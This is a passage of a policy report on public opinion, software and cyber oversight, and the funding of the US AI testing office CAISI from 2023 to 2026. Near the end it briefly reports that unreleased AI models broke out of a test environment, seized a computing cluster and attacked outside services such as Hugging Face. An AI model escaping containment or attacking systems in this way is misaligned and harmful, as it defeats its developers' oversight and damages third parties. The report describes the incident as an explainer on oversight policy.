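Related experiments help explain why voluntary action can reduce support for policy. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government encouraged people to save electricity. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) used this campaign to test whether people who remember their own efforts want less government action. According to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues*, Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan. Half of the surveys included a checklist of energy-saving actions, and people who received it were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

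The checklist only reminded people of what they had already done to cut their electricity use, so actual progress was the same in both groups. A checklist with a single very easy action had no effect, which suggests that people need to feel they have made real progress before they turn against government action. When Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people from the other group, those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. He also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves caused this change, but the result was inconclusive.

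Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar effect in a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home, which made them less supportive of climate policy for farming.

Offering an easy policy can also reduce support for a harder one. When American respondents were offered only a carbon tax, 70 per cent were in favour. When they could also sign households up to renewable energy by default, only 55 per cent wanted the tax, alone or with the default. The tax would have cut emissions much more, but people thought the two policies were about equally effective. Alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy, reacted similarly. Their support for the tax was 76 per cent if they considered it first and 59 per cent if they considered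 the default first.

Accurate information removed the effect. In another sample, 60 per cent of people supported the tax after considering the renewable default, compared with 72 per cent of those who had also learned how little the default would reduce emissions. The default itself remained just as popular. An AI overseer that publishes what a voluntary safeguard fails to catch might therefore protect support for stronger oversight without turning people against the safeguard. This would require the overseer to exist already and people to read its reports.

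*Moderating spillover* found that thinking about their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces people's support for policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, such as when the policy was described as costing individuals money rather than industry. A carbon tax fits that description better than a rule for AI developers does, so the Japanese result may not apply well to AI. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting each action as a step towards a larger goal. A company could likewise describe its safety tests as preparation for a law, though one that hoped to avoid the law would presumably describe them as proof that the law was unnecessary.

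### What people say about regulating AI

Polls on AI find broad support for regulation. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in August 2024, 58 per cent of Americans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. AI experts answered in almost the same proportions. But 62 per cent of the public had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. People can hold both opinions if, as in Aghion and colleagues' model of distrust, they prefer a regulator they expect to be bad to companies they expect to be worse.

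In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. This is a better question than one about regulation in general because it mentions a downside, but the downside is vague and falls mostly on people other than the respondent.

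In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed more than 3,500 British people, and 88 per cent thought it important that the government or a regulator could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. The institutes did not ask respondents how many engineers the regulator should employ to identify dangerous products.

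Survey answers can depend heavily on wording. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the bill to Californians as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophes if they did not take appropriate care. In three polls that summer, between 59 and 70 per cent supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it as bringing a new state agency, fines for small start-ups and "orders from state bureaucrats". In its poll, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

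The Chamber's question was loaded, but the contrast is relevant to oversight capacity. People think of the benefit when they hear about safety tests and of bureaucrats when they hear about an agency, though those bureaucrats would be the ones checking the tests. Opponents of a real budget proposal would use the Chamber's description, so a poll that mentions only safety tests probably overstates the support that would remain after a campaign.

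Fewer surveys cover officials. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*, by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI. Democrats were more consistently in favour, but Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. The change fits the idea that a visible new capability creates demand for rules even without a disaster, though other events that year could also explain it. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

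Experiments on AI have mostly varied descriptions of its dangers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Campaigners who warn about extreme risks may therefore not be reducing concern about immediate ones. But concern is less directly linked to government spending than support for regulation is.

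In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy and recorded who followed the links, which measured behavior rather than stated opinions. Stories attracted as much engagement as expert information. This gives some support to the theory of focusing events, since a disaster makes a compelling story, but clicking on a link doesn't commit a legislator to any action.

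All of these surveys took place before the AI incidents of summer 2026, so they can't show how those incidents changed opinion. Measuring a change would require polls with the same wording from before and after the incidents. If support for rules was already at 80 per cent, it had little room to rise. A serious incident might instead change how strongly people feel, which a question with only two answers would not measure.

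### From opinion to budgets

People can tell a pollster that AI needs rules without giving anything up. Support for a policy can fall sharply when researchers describe what it would cost. In one of the carbon tax experiments, 72 per cent of people favoured the tax when the description played down its cost to them, but only 46 per cent did when told that transport and heating would become more expensive.

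People also vote for rules that they don't follow when they shop. Majorities have supported bans on farming practices while most consumers kept buying products from farms that used them. These voters may have been insincere or uninformed, but their choices could also be consistent. One shopper who pays more for eggs has little effect on how farmers treat hens, whereas a ban makes everyone pay and changes the whole industry. The gap between voting and buying therefore doesn't prove that voters would refuse to pay for regulation.

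The cost of an AI testing body is too small to explain why governments don't fund one generously. CAISI's budget of about $10 million a year comes to about 8 cents for each of America's roughly 130 million households. Raising it to the $80 million that the Associated Press's comparison implies for its British counterpart would cost each household about 54 cents more. Few of the people who told Gallup they would accept slower AI development would object to that. Oversight could impose larger costs on developers and their customers, depending on what the testers find and what powers they have.

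A better explanation is that few people choose a candidate because of AI oversight. Through 2025, Americans rarely mentioned AI when Gallup asked them to name the country's most important problem. Suppose that 80 per cent of voters want more oversight and 20 per cent don't. If 2 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a politician who does nothing loses 1.6 per cent of all voters. If 10 per cent of the opponents would change theirs, a politician who acts loses 2 per cent, so the politician does better by ignoring the majority. Company donations would strengthen the incentive to do nothing, as Stigler's theory predicts.

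A legislature can also satisfy public demand for rules by passing a law that provides little oversight. Voters worried about floodgate software would probably welcome the imaginary Floodgate Software Act, and most would never learn that its inspectorate had only two clerks. A poll a year later might find less demand for oversight because people thought the government had dealt with the problem. Werfel's results make this plausible, since his respondents lost interest in a tax after merely recalling what they had already done.

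Legislators can also fund oversight that the public has hardly discussed. After Three Mile Island, the House voted almost unanimously for training nuclear inspectors, without strong public demand for it. The proposal was cheap, few people opposed it, and voting against it would have been hard to explain.

Pollsters could better approximate the decision legislators face by asking about a specific sum and its alternative uses. They might ask whether Congress should spend another $70 million a year on testing advanced AI models, spend it on cancer research, or leave it with taxpayers. They could then ask whether a candidate's position on this would affect the respondent's vote. The first question would measure support for government capacity rather than for rules, and the second would show whether politicians had an electoral reason to respond to that support.

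## Oversight of critical software

The United States has no agency that inspects software in general. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's software as part of the airliner, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a pacemaker's software. But most of the software that runs offices, shops and power companies goes into use without prior government review.

### Why most software has no safety regulator

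Existing regulators took on oversight of aircraft and medical software. The FAA was already approving every aircraft design when computers began to control aircraft, so it could treat the software as another part of the aircraft. An industry committee published the first American standard for aircraft software in 1982, and later versions require the most evidence for programs whose failure could cause a crash. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software faults, and at least three died. The FDA needed no new law to make the manufacturer correct the machine.

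Because these agencies oversee the software most likely to kill people, the remaining software rarely causes the kind of accident that might have led Congress to regulate it. Its failures mostly cause delays and financial losses. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and stopped thousands of flights. The update caused billions of dollars in losses, but few victims lost enough to campaign about it.

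Customers find it hard to sue over software failures. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for failures or limit compensation to roughly what the customer paid, and American courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. In Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, governments turn to inspection when firms can avoid paying damages. Software companies have used contracts to avoid damages for decades, but governments have not set up an inspector for them. This counts against the theory unless the harm was too small to justify one.

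Ordinary software also changes too often for the kind of approval an aircraft gets. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) describes a worldwide Microsoft email failure in November 2026. One cause was a defect in a fix Microsoft had rolled out in July. The company's tests had missed the defect partly because they focused on weaker hardware. A regulator that held back every update for a month might have found it, but would also have delayed fixes for security holes that attackers were already using.

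### From SolarWinds to the 2021 executive order

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the spies used the code to enter at least nine federal agencies. Those customers had followed the usual security advice by keeping their software up to date, but the weakness was at the supplier, which no agency inspected.

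On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, shut down after criminals locked its business computers and demanded a ransom. Drivers queued for petrol in several states. Five days later President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity. Officials had been drafting it since the SolarWinds attack, and much of it dealt with the security of software that the government buys, a subject that had little to do with pipelines. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows, in which an event creates an opportunity to adopt a proposal that already exists.

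The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), an existing regulator, took on pipeline cybersecurity after the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack. Until then, it had given pipeline companies only voluntary security guidelines, and the GAO had found that its pipeline branch shrank to a single full-time post in 2014. Within three weeks of the attack, the TSA required companies to report cyber incidents, and in July it ordered specific protections.

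The executive order led to software suppliers signing a form about their security practices. It also created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate serious incidents.

### The supplier's word

In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to collect attestations, forms on which suppliers declared that they followed a list of secure development practices. It approved the final form in March 2024, almost three years after the 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. The policy let agencies accept a supplier's declaration without examining the software.

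In his last week in office, Biden signed another order that would have written the form into federal purchasing rules. It also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to check a sample of the declarations against evidence from suppliers. President Trump withdrew both instructions in June 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry took the retreat on purchasing rules as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

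The requirement ended on 23 January 2026. Vought, who heads the budget office, called it "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and complained that it did not address insecure hardware. He told each agency to keep an inventory of its software and hardware and to set its own policy according to risk. Agencies may still ask for the form and may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

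Not everyone in the industry had found the form a burden. Steve Lipner, who directs the software security industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard anyway. His main objection was that the form covered only some of the practices in that standard. The form may have been a greater burden for small suppliers without such a programme.

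Vought's decision removed a rule but very little oversight capacity, because the government had never built a way to check suppliers' answers. An agency that now wants to check its own suppliers needs its own experts.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes the board as loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The Cyber Safety Review Board was much weaker. It could not demand documents or testimony, so it depended on voluntary cooperation. It could review only cases assigned by the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA. CISA also managed and funded the board.

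The 2021 order directed the board to begin with a review of the SolarWinds attack, but the board never completed one. Its three finished reviews covered a flaw in the widely used free software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into senior officials' email. In April 2024 the board blamed the email intrusion on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. The board had no legal force, but it could publicly criticise one of the government's largest suppliers, at least when that supplier cooperated.

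In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the department's memo, which ended the memberships of several advisory committees and gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and that review ended too.

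Four Democratic senators asked the department in May 2025 to bring the board back. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted a review of its structure first, because the board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. His worry was reasonable, since some members came from private companies and might have to judge a competitor. The department has not announced new members.

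The board had gained supporters of the kind Carpenter's theory describes, including senators and security experts, but they had no vote on whether to keep it. Because the board had been created by executive order, the department needed only a memo to remove all its members.

The gap became more visible in November 2026, when four large institutions had computer failures within six days. Hanson reports that the FAA stopped departures at every airport in the country after instability spread across 17 of its 22 high-altitude traffic centres. Airlines and other operators then cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stoppage. Microsoft wrote its own report on its email failure, and the FAA is investigating its network alongside the contractor that had been installing a router there. No federal agency has published a report that examines the failures together.

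Officials have not linked any of them to hackers. It is uncertain whether the old board would have investigated them, since none of its completed reviews concerned an accident. Lauren Zabierek, a former CISA official, argues that the distinction between accidents and attacks shouldn't matter, because a faulty update can do harm without an attacker.

Two bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed an independent board in September 2026, before the outages. It would have subpoena power and a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in the week after the outages began, would place a board inside CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major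 Cyber Incidents*, that board would have no regulatory or enforcement authority but could vote to start its own investigations. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

### Staff and money at CISA

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018, two years before the SolarWinds attack was discovered. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to take security measures, but it can only advise most private companies. Its annual budget rose from about $2.0 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2023, much faster than inflation.

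The second Trump administration reversed CISA's growth. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people left in the first months of 2025, many through buyouts, and that losses passed a third of the workforce by the end of that year. The administration also asked Congress to make the cut permanent by reducing funded positions from 3,732 to 2,649 and the budget by nearly $500 million, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025).

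Congress was less willing to cut. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported that a January 2026 spending bill set CISA's budget at $2.6 billion, about $300 million below the previous level. In a statement with the bill, lawmakers told the agency to keep as many staff as the money paid for. They evidently doubted that funding alone would guarantee this, and with good reason, because people had been leaving posts Congress had already funded.

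By June the homeland security secretary was saying that CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. Yet the administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would eliminate about 867 positions and cut $385 million, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* (2026). In an August letter to the GAO, a group of lawmakers pointed out this conflict (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). In September about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance.

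On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in important roles, expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months, and had been exempted from the usual hiring limits. At a hearing the week before, witnesses and senators had said the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Even if all the recruits arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will still be several hundred employees below that level. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) notes that the White House did not give an expected total.

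The hiring plans predate the November outages by several months, so the outages can't explain this change of direction. New AI models that are good at finding software flaws are a more likely cause. The earlier cuts also don't fit the idea that safety makes oversight look unnecessary. They came while officials were still dealing with Salt Typhoon, and the administration justified them as a way to save money and as a response to CISA's past work on misinformation, which it called censorship.

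### What outlasted the attention

Downs expected agencies created during a period of public alarm to survive after people lost interest. The American record since 2021 is mixed.

| Measure | Legal basis | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order, 2021 | No members since January 2025 |
| Supplier attestations | Budget office memo, 2022 | Each agency decides since January 2026 |
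| Growth of CISA | Act of Congress, 2018, and yearly appropriations | Lost over a third of its staff in 2025, now hiring |
| FDA review of device cybersecurity | Act of Congress, 2022 | In force |

The FDA's entry comes from a December 2022 law that requires makers of connected medical devices to give the agency a plan for handling security flaws and a list of software components before they can sell a new device.

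The two measures that rested only on presidential authority ended soon after the presidency changed hands, while the two that rested on statutes survived. Despite its statute, CISA still lost much of its expertise. These are only four cases, and the legal basis may not explain the difference. The FDA's new power had few political opponents and went to an agency that already reviewed the devices, so it might have survived even as an executive order.

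### The European Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union chose a permanent law, the Cyber Resilience Act, that covers nearly all connected products. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, citing past attacks such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, but no single disaster forced the Commission to act that year. Its main arguments were that buyers could not judge a product's security, that an insecure product could harm people in other countries, and that different national rules would divide the European market. The first two are textbook market failures, and the third resembles the American railways' need for a single type of coupler.

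The act came into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act exempts medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules, so in Europe too the sector regulators kept responsibility for the software they already oversaw.

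The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies had until then shared information about flaws mainly through voluntary arrangements. A manufacturer must now report any flaw in its products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. It has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. For an exploited flaw, it must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

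These reports go through a website that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs with a contractor's help. The site opened on the day the duty began, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. A national cybersecurity team receives each report and normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries. The European Commission says the team may delay this for security reasons in exceptional cases. The exception matters because a list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

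Reporting gives governments information, but someone still has to check whether products meet the rules. Each member state must appoint a market surveillance authority to do this, as ENISA will not. The act requires governments to give these authorities enough money and cybersecurity staff, but sets no figure for either. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves, though some riskier ones need an outside assessor, so the authorities will see many products only after something has gone wrong.

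Member states also have a reason to leave the work to one another. When inspectors in one country force a faulty router off the market, it usually disappears from the others too, so a government can benefit from inspections it didn't pay for. If many governments reason this way, the act could end up like America's first steamboat law, which set clear duties but had too few competent people to enforce them. The national budgets for 2027 and 2028 will be the first test of whether governments will fund enforcement.

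### What HACMS and seL4 demonstrated

The act was a response to insecure software, so it provides little evidence about the safer-systems expectation. Two formal verification projects are better tests because their results were clear and well known to governments.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, a laboratory funded by the Australian government, completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of code do what its specification requires. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor works correctly. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, and the part specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, compared with about two to design and write the kernel.

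At that rate, one person verifies about 790 lines a year. A program with 10 million lines would need more than 12,000 person-years, and probably far more, because the difficulty of proofs tends to grow faster than the length of programs. The doubled cost that Atlas Computing cites is more optimistic, but it is unlikely to hold for a large, old program that was written without proof in mind.

The other project was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which the American defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. Hired attackers first showed they could take control of a small drone and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Engineers then replaced important parts of the software with verified components, including seL4 on the helicopter. In 2015 the attackers had six weeks and access to one part of the helicopter's computer, but they could not reach the systems that flew it. According to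 Atlas Computing, one of the attackers doubted he could even think of a way to try if the technology were fully deployed.

The same kind of attackers succeeded before the change and failed after it, which is better evidence than exists for most security products. However, one team's failure does not prove that nobody could succeed, and the engineers verified only the most important parts.

DARPA responded by funding more research. A later programme, PROVERS, is meant to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers at defence companies. That may lead to safer equipment, but it gives no regulator new staff or powers. HACMS and seL4 do not seem to have led any government to require verified software or to fund inspectors to check it.

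The clearest official demand for proof came decades before HACMS, in the early 1980s, when the US Defense Department published criteria for rating the security of computers, known as the Orange Book. The highest rating required a mathematically verified design. Few products ever earned it. Officials settled for what suppliers could provide, and the government's general policy for shared computers, adopted in 1987, required only a much lower rating by 1992.

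Aviation comes closer to the safer-systems expectation. In 2013 the FAA recognised a standard that lets manufacturers use mathematical proof in place of some tests of aircraft software. Manufacturers still rely mostly on tests and reviews, so Atlas Computing overstates the role of formal methods when it calls them the de facto standard for flight-critical software, citing a paper from 1995. But the FAA already employed software specialists and could at least accept proof as evidence, while no equivalent agency exists for email servers or payroll programs.

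### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe programming languages are a cheaper safeguard. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not, and attackers often exploit such mistakes. Languages such as Rust automatically prevent most of these mistakes. In 2019 Microsoft said that about 70 per cent of the security flaws it fixed each year involved memory. Google began writing much of its new Android code in memory-safe languages, and such flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024.

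Memory safety is also easy to verify. An inspector can see which language a program uses and search for the sections where a programmer has switched off the protection, which takes far less skill than judging a specification. Yet memory safety has not produced a rule, which suggests that a safeguard can be cheap and easy to check without governments requiring it.

American agencies instead gave advice. In February 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director urged companies to adopt memory-safe languages and use formal methods more. That October CISA and the FBI asked makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish a plan for memory safety by 1 January 2026, but set no penalty for not doing so. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led CISA's campaign for more secure design, left the agency in spring 2025. Vought's memo, issued three weeks after the deadline, does not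 mention memory safety.

The cost of replacing old code is one good reason for caution. Companies depend on billions of lines of C and C++, and rewriting them could introduce new faults. A rule that covered only new products would avoid much of this cost, but it would still need a body to enforce it and a group that cared enough to demand it. Railway workers campaigned for safer couplers because they knew the old ones caused workers to lose fingers, but people whose records leak through a memory error rarely learn that the programming language contributed to it.

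### AI-assisted proof and official requirements

AI tools that write proofs could change the cost of verification, but there is no clear sign that they had changed any official software requirement by late 2026. The options that Vought offers agencies include guidance on secure development and lists of software and hardware components, but none involves proof. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require formal verification or any particular programming language.

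Its technical standards could still require proofs for some products. European standards bodies are writing the standards in stages, and some are not due until 2027. Manufacturers can show compliance by following the finished standards. If cheap proofs lead to a new requirement, it might well appear in these standards, or in aviation, where the FAA already knows how to assess a proof. An American agency that buys software could also ask for proof in a contract today, but it would need someone on staff who could tell whether the supplier had proved the right thing.

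## The United States record on AI oversight, 2023 to 2026

Congress gave the federal office that tests frontier AI models up to $10 million for each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. During that time the office changed its name twice and had several heads, and AI agents became capable enough to break out of one company's test environment and attack another company. Three years of one government's record can't establish a general rule, but the order of events can count against some explanations of why governments invest in oversight.

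### From the 2023 order to CAISI

In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. Two days later the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, which would develop tests and evaluate models. No AI disaster had happened before these steps. Their likeliest triggers are the abilities of models like ChatGPT, which had come out eleven months before the order, and the efforts of people who worried about the successors to those models.

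The institute could not compel anyone to cooperate. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let it examine new models before and after release.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, ending its reporting requirement. The institute survived, although the Commerce Department had founded it to help carry out the order. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and presented the change as a move away from regulation. Voluntary testing continued, with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which like the institute had no statute of its own, lost all its members in January 2025. CAISI may have fared better because companies found it useful, or because the new administration could change its mission without closing it.

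FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* confirms that the appropriation was the same, $10 million, in all three years. Fiscal 2025 involved little choice, because Congress funded it with a year-long stopgap law, as Federal Budget IQ notes, and such laws mostly repeat the previous year's amounts. According to a letter to appropriators from House members (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, received $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, so CAISI's share was about half of 1 per cent. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of staff costs, $10 million pays for about 28 technical employees.

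The flat budget fits the idea that governments neglect oversight when nothing has gone wrong, since AI had caused no disaster to serve as a focusing event. But it fits other explanations equally well, including budget pressure across NIST and fear of slowing American companies.

### Mythos and a head who lasted four days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). The response included the White House task force and what IFP calls an impromptu meeting between bank chief executives and Treasury and Federal Reserve officials.

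That same month, the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says reports attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over but resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then also became CAISI's acting director.

Burns's removal shows one difficulty in staffing any AI oversight body. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them, so a government that distrusts one of those companies may reject some of the best candidates. Conflicts of interest were also a reasonable concern, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But if that had been the main concern, the government should have raised it before hiring him.

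CAISI then became less visible. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Testing continued, so the office may have kept all of its technical ability, but it lost a way to build the public reputation that Carpenter considers so important.

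### Two ways around CAISI

The administration was still willing to intervene. By July 2026 it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, were an existing power, so the Commerce Department could apply them to a model without a new AI law.

CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the results had little effect. It attributes the decision to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. According to reporting that Transformer cites, none of the seven officials in the first discussions worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. The treasury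 secretary and the chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

This account is uncertain because Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources, and officials may have used CAISI's results without saying so. Still, the restrictions show that a government can stop a model quickly even when its testers are few and poorly placed. Other developers can learn little from the restrictions about what would get their own models blocked, because the administration had published no standard for models to meet.

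The administration had also set up a more regular process, but mostly outside CAISI. Executive Order 14409, which was in place by early June, asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop classified tests of cyber capabilities, consulting NIST among other bodies, and the NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold.

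Federal capacity therefore extends beyond CAISI's budget. The NSA employs many skilled hackers and its spending is secret, so the government may have become much better at examining models without any public sign. But companies take part voluntarily, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that they may stay away because they can't see the tests or check that officials apply them consistently. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres do the assessments, which would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year.

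### What H.R. 9363 would and would not do

The main attempt to give CAISI a permanent basis is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for that vote, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

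At the Institute for Progress's rate, $20 million would pay for about 57 technical employees. The centre could also pay up to 15 specialists as much as the vice-president's salary. Its director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. That access might have made CAISI harder to ignore during the Mythos dispute.

The bill would keep CAISI's tests voluntary for developers and expressly deny the centre's director any power to make or enforce rules. No American government, federal or local, could use information that a company shared with the centre to regulate the related activity. If a company volunteered a model and internal records showing that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the centre could warn the National Security Council, but a regulator could not use those records as grounds for restricting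 the model. This limit should make companies more willing to share information, but it should also make that information less useful.

The bill would make publication optional, so it would have allowed the June halt. The centre would expire five years after the bill became law. If the bill passed at the end of 2026, the centre would close near the start of its last fiscal year of authorised funding.

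Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources said that House rules kept the bill from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million. Both explanations could be true. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

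An authorisation also only permits funding, which other committees have to provide each year. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, an increase of up to 50 per cent in its appropriation. A two-year federal loan had already raised CAISI's 2026 budget to about that level, so the increase would roughly replace the loan when the loan runs out. The committee also wanted part of the money to go to grants on the security and location tracking of AI chips, which would leave less for testing models.

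President Trump, by contrast, asked Congress to cut NIST, CAISI's parent institute, by 54 per cent, while the House committee proposed cutting it by 30 per cent, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). More than half of the House's reduction comes from construction, so much of it would not fall on CAISI's colleagues at NIST. Trump's request appeared in April, too soon for Mythos to have had much effect on a budget that takes months to prepare.

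MeriTalk reports that the same request would add $215 million to the $235 million budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The increase is mainly for policing technology theft and trade investigations. The administration was evidently willing to pay for officials who control the movement of technology. The increase it sought for them was more than 20 times CAISI's entire appropriation.

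### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Theories of policy windows treat this kind of event as an opportunity. It was sudden, widely reported and easy to describe, and Obernolte's bill had already been drafted.

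The House Science Committee happened to hold a hearing the day after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack. Obernolte said the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the office would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science adviser, agreed that CAISI could benefit from more resources and said the government needed to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty".

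Obernolte had asked for the same $100 million four weeks earlier. The attack strengthened his argument but didn't change the amount he wanted or lead to a new vote on the bill. In mid-November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, still listed no action after the June committee vote. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

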